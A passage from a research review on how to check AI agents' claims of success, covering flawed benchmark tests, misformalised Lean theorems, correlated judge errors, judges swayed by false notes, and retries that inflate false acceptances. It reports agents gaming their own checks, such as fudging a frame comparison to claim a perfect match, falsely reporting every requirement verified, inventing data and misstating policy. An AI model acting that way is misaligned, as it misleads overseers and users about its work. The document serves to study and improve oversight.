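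The paper describes this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. But in the record it describes, the agent was optimising for speed, as the task had asked, and its own tests on 500 random matrices of each size found no failures. A later stress test with entries of very different magnitudes did report a 2 × 2 failure, and the delivered file kept the shortcut. That seems careless at best, but it doesn't show that the agent was aiming at gaps in the benchmark's tests. A gate would have accepted a faulty program whatever the agent's motive.

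### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench takes its problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and must repair the code. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests taken from the developers' own repair. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what happened when engineers looked again. The February audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers on each. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

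- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For a problem in the code-analysis tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so correct repairs that don't use it fail with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
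- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found errors in 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

Strict tests also favour models that already know the expected answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Passing such a test is partly evidence that the model saw the fix in training.

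OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

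Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, while the agents chose it for only 4.1%.

The success rates also look suspicious in light of the audit. The best rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 percentage points of the best rate must come from broken tasks. Models presumably passed those because the tests were weak, or because they guessed or remembered what strict tests required.

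Developers write such tests to confirm their own change, not to define every acceptable solution. An airline would make the same mistake if it recorded how one employee issued a refund and rejected any agent that took different steps. Matching the recorded steps wouldn't be enough either, because, as Zhu and Cai point out, an agent can match a reference call without authorisation and without reaching the desired state.

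### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean's kernel can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one somebody wanted. The earlier theorem that 8,633 is not prime becomes worthless if its author leaves out the requirement that both factors exceed 1:

```
theorem composite' : ∃ a b : Nat, a * b = 8633 :=
  ⟨1, 8633, by decide⟩
```

The proof is valid, but the same argument works for every prime number.

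Other mistakes produce a formal statement about a different operation from the one intended. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who uses this operation to formalise claims about ordinary subtraction can prove the false claim that a − b is never negative. They can also refute the true claim that (a − b) + b always equals a, because Lean evaluates (3 − 5) + 5 as 5.

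Such errors can be common when a program writes its own formal statements. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) evaluated Aristotle, an automated prover for Lean from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from an analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. For 97.6% of the problems, Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. A gate that accepted every valid proof as a solution would therefore have been wrong about at least 31% of the proofs it accepted. This is a self-published evaluation of one system, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere.

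*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of formalised open problems that Google DeepMind maintains. It calls an unfaithful formal statement a misformalisation and distinguishes three causes:

- The original text was clear, and the translation into Lean was wrong.
- The original text was accurate but left out a detail.
- The original text was not what its author meant.

A Lean expert can often correct a translation error, but a mistake in the original text may require someone who knows the mathematics. After several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978, mathematicians refined the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a separate category for original problems that are ambiguous or false. Writing a condition sometimes reveals that the request was unclear, so it can be useful even before anyone runs the check.

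The required format can also change the question. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. *FrontierMath Erdős* accepts only claims that a model can prove or disprove, so it replaces the problem with three conjectures, one for each number. Disproving the conjecture for 5 would be a major discovery, but it would leave open whether the answer is 6 or 7.

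A mismatch between a Lean proof and the accompanying paper is less serious. Anders Hansen's Cambridge team found one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but Hindustan Times reports that he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. A gate could then accept the theorem but would have to leave the paper's argument undecided.

### The right result by the wrong route

Some requests come with rules about how to do the work. An airline agent has to follow the refund policy and tell the customer the truth about it, even if the customer mentions neither. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested how often agents on τ-bench reached the required state while breaking such rules. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each.

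GPT-5 then judged the transcripts against six conditions. A run passed only if the agent:

- followed the policy in its actions
- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data correctly
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

If U is 1 when the benchmark counts a run as a success and 0 otherwise, and each I is 1 when the agent meets that condition and 0 when it doesn't, the stricter score is

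```
U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆
```

A single violation therefore turns a success into a failure.

| Model | Retail successes | With all six conditions | Airline successes | With all six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one condition. Cao and colleagues call these "corrupt successes", and Advani contrasts them with "false successes".

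The 27–78% range includes runs disqualified for false statements as well as runs with forbidden actions. In the airline domain, actions that broke the policy made up 24 to 35% of the violations, and false statements about the policy or the data made up 35 to 65%, depending on the model. Mistral, for example, miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. These are real failures, but a misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does, and an airline would probably want to weigh them differently.

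GPT-5 was both the judge and the best performer, so the judging may also have favoured it. Human reviewers confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 reported errors, and about 94 to 95% of the 131 corrupt airline successes. The judge therefore rarely invented violations, but these checks don't measure how many it missed, so GPT-5's own rate could be too low.

The study also found faults in τ-bench's conditions. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

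Most of the six conditions need a written policy or a recorded statement to compare with the agent's behaviour, so they could catch a breach of the refund policy but not of an unwritten norm that every experienced employee knows. Cao and colleagues leave such norms for later work.

### Who writes the condition

One reply to the sceptics is to have somebody other than the agent write the condition. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that turns research papers into Lean proofs, the agents receive their target theorems in a separate file. They proved all seven targets from two papers. A discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) describes a paper that made a similar defence of its proof, which was thousands of lines long and written almost entirely by ChatGPT. The paper argued that readers needn't fear a proof of the wrong theorem, because the statement was already in the Formal Conjectures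 library.

This prevents the agent from choosing an easier target and should reduce errors like Aristotle's, but the condition can still be wrong. Developers wrote the SWE-bench tests with no agent involved, and many were still unsuitable. *FrontierMath Erdős* takes 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures. A program formalised the other 18, and one of the benchmark's designers reviewed each statement.

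If an agent has to write the statement, a second check can compare it with the request, but that check can be too strict. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026), another system for formalising research, forbid agents from weakening a theorem, adding assumptions that make it trivial or replacing it with something easier. They also require the standard library's name for a concept where a suitable one exists. A statement that spells out the property instead of using that name counts as wrong, even if it is mathematically equivalent. This rule probably makes statements easier to compare, but it also rejects some correct ones.

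### Testing the check with deliberate errors

Mutation testing measures how strong a check is. Testers make small deliberate errors in a correct program, run the check on each faulty version, called a mutant, and count how many it catches. The same method works for the state of a database. These five mutants test the refund condition from the start of the report, which covers only the refund row for R1:

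| Deliberate error | Caught? |
|---|---|
| A second refund for R1 | Yes |
| An amount of 586.00 | Yes |
| A refund to card_2 | Yes |
| A refund still in the queue | Yes |
| The customer's other reservation cancelled | No |

The score is four out of five, and the one failure shows what to add. Testers can also use mutants to decide what a check should read. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) describes Gay and colleagues' method for doing this automatically.

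A high score can mislead because it depends on which errors the tester thought of. The benchmark's nine matrices would probably have caught most ordinary mutants of the eigenvector program, such as one with a reversed sign. They would have missed the agent's actual error unless somebody had varied the size of the entries.

Mutation testing is still better than counting how much code the tests run. The benchmark's speed test would look thorough by that count, although nothing checked its 900 answers. Measures that take the oracle into account are meant to avoid this, but *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) covers only seven publications on the structural measures of this type.

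Mutants can't reveal that a check is too strict. To detect this, testers need several different correct solutions, all of which should pass. A single correct repair to pylint that didn't define `get_annotation` would have exposed the faulty test.

### Asking a person to confirm

Before the agent starts, the airline could show the customer the condition in plain words: "Refund $686.00 to the card you paid with, and change nothing else." This should work well for catching conditions that check the wrong thing, since most customers would notice the wrong reservation or card. They are less likely to notice a missing clause about duplicate refunds.

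Experts also miss faults. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% of those that passed review were still flawed. To see that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that nobody has written yet.

Human review is more promising when the condition is much shorter than the work. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis developed with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that two organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative, checked whether the code stated the correct hypothesis and proved it. They expressed confidence in the proof, although no conventional written explanation exists. Experts can read the statement and the definitions it depends on, even though nobody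 could carefully read all 17 million lines. What was asked was also unusually clear, because mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis says.

Repeated attempts by AI systems can show reviewers where to look for faulty tests and statements. OpenAI found the faulty SWE-bench tests by starting with problems that a strong model kept failing. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AI systems on their statements, and each run may solve a problem or reveal a faulty statement that needs revision. A surprisingly easy proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement.

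### Comparing the remedies

Nobody seems to have compared these remedies on the same requests. A useful experiment would start with several hundred real requests and results from several different agents. The people who made the requests would judge each result without seeing the condition or whether the gate accepted the result. They can miss damage to data they never see, so a specialist should also inspect the state.

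The working agent, a separate model that sees only the request, and a person could then each write conditions for every request. The researchers would test each condition as first written, after repairing it using mutants and alternative correct solutions, and after the requester confirms it. They would mainly measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each combination of writer and stage, along with the time people spent. With separate samples, it would take about 430 bad results per method to distinguish reliably between false acceptance rates of 10% and 5%.

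In mathematics, a test that takes less work would be to have two experts formalise the same problem independently, then have a prover try to show in Lean that their statements are equivalent. A proof that they differ would mean that at least one expert had misread the problem or made a mistake in Lean. A proof of equivalence would be good evidence that both statements are right, unless the experts had misunderstood the problem in the same way.

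## Is the checker independent of the agent it checks?

Even a well-written condition gives little protection if the checker makes the same mistake as the agent. Many designers try to prevent this by running the check in a new session, where the checker does not have the agent's reasoning and can use its own tools to inspect the files or the database. The adjudicator in *VeriHarness* is a fresh run of the same model, and StateAct's finish gate also starts without the agent's messages.

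Sceptics reply that a new session can still share the cause of the agent's error. If the same model reads the same files and misunderstands the request in the same way, it will probably reach the same wrong verdict. The research mostly supports the sceptics, especially when the checker has to rely on the agent's own evidence.

### Four kinds of independence

Suppose an airline's agent refunds $6.86 instead of $686.00 and reports success. A checker could miss the error for four different reasons:

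| What the checker shares with the agent | How the wrong refund passes |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The checker reads a receipt that the agent wrote, which gives the amount as $686.00 |
| Implementation | The checker reads the payment through the same software library as the agent, and the library displays 686 cents as $686 |
| Model | The checker is the same model, or a close relative, and misreads the fare rules in the same way |
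| Specification | Somebody typed 6.86 into the refund condition, and both the agent and the checker follow it |

A checker can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. If a model from another company reads the agent's receipt, the model is separate but the evidence is shared. A short program that queries the card processor's ledger uses no model, but it will still pass the refund if it takes the expected amount from the agent. Rules about who may write a record protect only the evidence. Starting a new session does not by itself change any of the four.

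### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of false claims, and a gate accepts a claim only if both pass it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of false claims (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose their misses are correlated. For each false claim, write 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if it doesn't. These values have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for each checker, so their correlation is

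```
ρ = (P(both miss) − 0.01) / 0.09
```

which rearranges to

```
P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ
```

| Correlation ρ | False claims that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches only 45% of the false claims that got past the first, compared with 90% if their errors were uncorrelated.

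When two checkers' errors are correlated, the share of false claims that both miss grows by a larger factor if the checkers are more accurate. If each checker misses 1% of false claims, both miss 0.01% when their errors are independent and about 0.5% when the correlation is 0.5, which is 50 times as many.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

Zhou and Lin (2026) report the measurement closest to this arithmetic in *JuryProbe*. They took true statements from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different developers judged the statements without looking anything up. The correlation between their misses averaged 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. If two checkers each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.4 would raise their joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%.

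When a number had been changed, all three judges accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as independent judges would have. The ratio rose to 18 for changed names. The correlations are similar in both cases, so the judges presumably missed fewer of the changed names, since the same correlation gives a larger ratio when errors are rarer.

Larger models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. These correlations cover all errors, not only false acceptances.

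Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

```
effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)
```

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the sentence pairs, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of these labels may be defensible. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

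*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten open-weight judges, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Using a checker from a different developer than the agent's probably still helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture. It also found higher correlations between more accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

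How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions that at least one of them got wrong. The share ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs of models. An airline that wants a second model as a checker should therefore measure the correlation on false claims from its own agent.

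Some gates send a claim to a human reviewer only when the judges disagree. This misses errors that the judges share, because the judges agree on those claims.

### When the checker relies on the agent's evidence

Zhou and Lin also ran the best available test of separate evidence. They gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each statement, and unanimous false acceptances fell to zero. Since the judges hadn't changed, the choice of models can't explain the improvement. This was a best case, because somebody had already found the right reference. When the judges used references from an ordinary keyword search, false acceptances still fell, but the judges also accepted fewer true statements.

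Agents often have good evidence and don't use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those, no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

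These numbers probably make agents look worse than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any in which an agent noticed the contradiction and went on to complete the task. The annotations were also made by a language model, and nobody has yet measured how closely people would agree with them.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. This is encouraging for using a separate session, but the estimate comes from reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with such a judge. In the other 28% of runs, the record contained nothing that contradicted the error, so a judge would probably have needed evidence from elsewhere.

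In one cited experiment, researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. About 3% of tasks succeeded when every message had to pass along a chain or through a hierarchy, compared with 53% when the agents could communicate more freely. The freer agents did better because the original evidence could still reach them by another path.

A checker can also lose its independence by sharing a brief with the agent it checks. In 10 of the 95 runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team never saw the real question. A checker that gets its instructions from the same manager can correctly confirm the answer to the wrong question. It should therefore receive the user's original request, as the compiler does in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*.

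### Reports that everything has been verified

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that an agent that has to invent its own standard can report success on tasks it failed. They compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, then looked closely at one, which ran the model Kimi K3 with the harness openJiuwen on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent failed 45 of the tasks. It wrote a final report in 35 of those failed runs, and each time it claimed that all the requirements had been verified.

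In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy and explained it away, for example as a fault in its own test program. Each time, the benchmark's grader failed the work on that point. The results show that a report of successful verification gave no warning of failure here, but they cover only the failures of one combination, so they don't show how often such reports are false in general.

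None of the harnesses gives the agent the grader's standard, so the agent has to build its own. In one task, it had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference picture exactly. It wrote its own model of the console and compared the model's output with the design's. After the agent made real repairs, a small mismatch remained. It removed the mismatch by comparing frame 40 of one output with frame 60 of the other, then reported a perfect match.

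The harness asked the agent to check every requirement again. The agent spent seven more turns doing so, used the same faulty comparison and reached the same conclusion. The grader found that 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. With a different harness, the same model also had to build its own standard, but it fixed the remaining defect and passed. An agent's own standard is therefore not always wrong, but when it is, repeating the check won't reveal the fault.

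A new session would not have helped much if it had inherited the frame comparison. The circular database check in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* failed for the same reason.

### A false note from an expert

A checker can abandon its own good evidence when someone tells it the answer. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four judge models in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Each judge received the full record of an agent's run and tools for inspecting the result. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the file, database and web-search parts of AJ-Bench.

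Each judge assessed every run three times without any hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with an added sentence stating, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The researchers compared both verdicts with the benchmarks' own checks and counted a harmful flip whenever the added sentence turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

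| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with a false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure is that the note overturned "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, which matches the average of Opus 4.7's rates on the five sources. Individual results ranged from 3% for Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified to 77% for Qwen3 on the database tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts, of which 36 were overturned.

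The judge that was most accurate without a note became the least accurate when given a false one. Sonnet was least affected by false notes, but it had also produced the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench runs it judged, so this may partly reflect a bias towards its own work.

A false note of success can lead a gate to accept work it should reject. Such notes overturned between 5% and 36% of correct rejections, depending on the source of the tasks. False notes of failure had a larger effect on four of the five sources, and overturned up to 61% of correct passes. An agent's confident report resembles a note of success, but the study didn't test whether a judge trusts an agent as much as a supposed expert.

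Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three failure modes:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but failed the run and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."
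- **Hallucination:** the judge invented a fact or a requirement to justify the note. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, one judge decided that the agent had worked in the wrong directory, although its own check showed the right one.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right. An agent had to analyse a database with about 240,000 current salaries, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. With a note of success, it looked only at the small table and rated the work 95% complete.

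Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful flips for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus. Brown and colleagues are inconsistent about which version of Opus the 75% describes. Their introduction and an appendix list Opus 4.6, but their main description of the analysis lists Opus 4.7. The flip rates and accuracy figures are for Opus 4.7.

A panel of three models assigned these labels. Three people labelled 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers, and over-trust was again the most common label, at 73%. The panel matched the people's labels 74% of the time, while its best member alone matched them 77% of the time. This fits Kohli's finding that a panel often does no better than its best judge.

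For the two Claude judges, the flip rate rose slightly with the number of turns they took. More investigation didn't protect them, but the rise doesn't show that investigating made them more gullible, because difficult cases probably take longer and are also easier to overturn.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker where a judge can settle the verdict by running tests. On average across the four judges, the note overturned 22% of correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, which has executable tests, and 34% on the file tasks. But the rate was only 21% for web searches, where there is nothing to execute, and 50% for database tasks, where a judge can query the answer. Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS also changed more than a third of their correct verdicts on SWE-bench. Tests may reduce the effect, but this study isn't good evidence for that.

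### What it costs to ignore the note

The researchers tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6. A note can also correct a wrong verdict, so they measured both effects:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One sentence warning the judge not to defer to a stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| A page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
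| A rule that the judge must cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second model call that reviews each verdict of failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-sentence warning worked best, but it removed more than half of the corrections. That loss is less serious than it looks because, across all four judges, only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, and another 29% came from the judge deferring to a note that happened to be right. The warning's benefit may be smaller in practice, since the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would face.

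Brown and colleagues want judges to weigh earlier verdicts properly instead of ignoring them. For a gate, it seems simpler to withhold earlier verdicts until the checker has recorded its own. If somebody has a specific concern, the gate can pass it on as a question. In a separate test with Sonnet, a note listing errors to look for influenced the judge much less than a note asserting that the errors were there. A gate could also show the checker the earlier verdict afterwards and let it change its own verdict only if it finds new evidence, but nobody seems to have tested this.

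### Ranking the separations

Giving the checker separate evidence has the strongest support, because Zhou and Lin changed the evidence while keeping the models the same. Experiments by Brown and colleagues also directly support hiding earlier verdicts from the checker.

The evidence for using a separate specification comes from failures such as the console and the garbled briefs. These show how a shared standard defeats a check, but not how many false acceptances a separate one would prevent. A separate model should help, though the measured correlations suggest it helps much less than people would expect from independent checkers. A fresh session may help too, but Zhang and colleagues' fresh critic also used a different model, so their results can't separate the two effects.

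There is the least evidence about separate implementations. Philipp had to remove a circular dependence on z3 from his checkers, which shows why separate implementations could matter. Nobody has measured how often such a dependence makes a gate accept an agent's false claim.

An experiment could rank all four. Researchers would collect several hundred false claims and about as many true ones from real agent runs, and determine which are true from records that neither the agents nor the checkers can change. The false claims should be the agents' own mistakes. Planted errors would make the checkers look more independent than they are, because they may not be errors the models tend to share.

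A fresh session would then check every claim under 16 conditions, which cover every combination of these choices:

- **Evidence:** the checker reads either the agent's files and logs or a source that the agent can't write.
- **Implementation:** it uses either the agent's tools or separately written ones.
- **Model:** it is either the agent's model or one from another developer.
- **Specification:** it uses either the agent's statement of the goal or one that a person wrote from the original request.

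The experiment would mainly measure how much each change reduces false acceptances, and how much it increases false rejections, undecided verdicts and computing time. About 300 false claims would usually be enough to distinguish a false acceptance rate of 1% from one of 5.5%. Repeating the experiment with the agent's closing report included would show whether checkers defer to the agent as they deferred to the supposed expert.

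## Do wrong acceptances stay rare under retries, selection and training?

People usually measure a gate's error rates once, on a fixed set of claims. In use, the gate may face an agent that tries again after every rejection, a program that picks the best of hundreds of candidates, or a training process that rewards whatever the gate accepts. These change which claims reach the gate, so they can change its error rates.

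*Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating AI agents, argues that when a check runs the code or verifies a proof, the specification limits its false acceptance rate, so the rate doesn't rise as agents search for answers that pass. It predicts that the rate does rise when the check is a model judge. The evidence supports the prediction about judges, but the rate can also rise for checks done by programs if their specifications have gaps.

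### From error rates to wrong acceptances

Let t be the share of incoming claims that are true, α the gate's false acceptance rate, and β the share of true claims that it accepts. The share of accepted claims that are wrong is then

```
w = (1 − t)·α / ((1 − t)·α + t·β)
```

Suppose a gate accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If 80% of the claims are true, the share of accepted claims that are false, w, is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.76), or 1.3%. If the agent moves to harder work and only 30% of its claims are true, w is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285), or 10.9%.

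Harder work can also worsen the error rates themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and decided whether to accept them. These are the results for answers that Haiku accepted without any change:

| Questions | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
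|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder still) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 85% |

Someone who had tested this gate only on the first set would have had no idea how badly it would do on the second.

### What a retry adds

If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in four independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

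This doesn't always raise the share of accepted claims that are wrong. If every new attempt is right 80% of the time, whatever the task, the share stays at 1.3%. But agents usually fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 800 of 1,000 tasks, never succeeds on the other 200, and tries again whenever the gate refuses:

| Tries allowed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share wrong |
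|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 798 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 800 | 29 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 800 | 37 | 4.4% |

On the first retry, the gate accepts 38 true claims and about 10 false ones that it had refused before. After that, nearly every additional claim it accepts is false. Retries help more if the agent can use the refusal to repair its work, as StateAct's agent did on six tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the gate's errors are independent from one try to the next. But a deterministic program that accepts a particular wrong answer will accept it every time. If the program accepts 5% of wrong answers, submitting the same wrong answer four times still gives only a 5% chance of acceptance. An agent that varies its answers, though, may eventually find a wrong one that passes, and that answer will keep passing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of the programs that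 score answers during training, found that their bugs let through recognisable families of wrong answers rather than random ones.

Randomised checks are more vulnerable to simple repetition. Ten rounds of Freivalds' matrix test accept a wrong product with probability at most 1/1024. But if the checker draws new vectors each time, someone who submits the same wrong product 100 times could have about a 9% chance of getting it accepted. The gate can prevent this by recording the products it refuses and rejecting them if they are resubmitted. This is safe because the test never refuses a correct product.

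### Picking the best of many candidates

Generating many candidates and keeping one that passes is like retrying many times at once. If the false acceptance rate is 5% and errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 wrong candidates will pass. A program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate also tends to favour candidates whose scores are too high.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested selection by choosing the best of up to 2,048 candidate programs. With only one candidate, the average true score was 0.079. With a check that executed the programs, the true score rose steadily to 0.831 as candidates were added. With a learned verifier, it peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, while the verifier's own score kept rising. The execution check probably had an advantage, because the experiment also used execution results as the truth when correcting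 the learned verifier. The result is therefore weak evidence about executable tests that have gaps.

Weak selection usually does less harm. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) measured how strongly a verifier influenced an agent's choice between data-analysis pipelines. On every data set, the verifier's effect on the agent's objective was less than 9% of the spread in accuracy, and using the verifier made no clear difference on most of them. On an e-commerce data set, however, accuracy was 67.5% with the verifier and 79.4% without it.

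### How many checks should a claim pass?

Sequential testing offers a way to control false acceptances when a reviewer checks one claim repeatedly. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the claim stays fixed while the reviewer asks for details and checks them:

1. The reviewer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, and starts with an evidence value of 1.
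2. Before each check, the reviewer needs an upper limit, q̄, on the probability that a false claim would pass it.
3. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄. A failed check ends the review with a refusal.
4. The reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and refuses it if the time for checks runs out first.

With δ at 5%, the evidence must reach 20. A round of Freivalds' test has a q̄ of 1/2 if the reviewer makes no mistakes, so each passed round doubles the evidence. Five passes, which raise it from 1 to 32, are enough. For a false claim, the expected evidence never exceeds 1, so the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This holds even if the claimant adapts its answers and the reviewer stops as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

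The number of checks grows quickly when each one reveals little. Suppose a conference schedule has 100 requirements and the reviewer checks one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict fails a correctly performed check only 1% of the time. If the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly, then

```
q̄ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991
checks needed = ln(20) / ln(1/0.991) ≈ 332
```

Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, under the same assumptions, would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks are most useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error.

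The guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to justify for AI agents. The limit on false passes must hold whatever the claimant says, so a model judge's average accuracy on a benchmark isn't enough. The reviewer must also remain reliable throughout, even if the claimant presents evidence confusingly, and nobody has tested whether people can do this. Each additional check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. In the researchers' five-round matrix example, with assumed rates of human error, the method guarantees acceptance of only 91% of true claims.

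The guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. A gate could divide the acceptable risk among a fixed number of attempts. To keep the total risk at 5% over four versions of an answer, it would limit each review to 1.25%, which takes seven Freivalds rounds instead of five.

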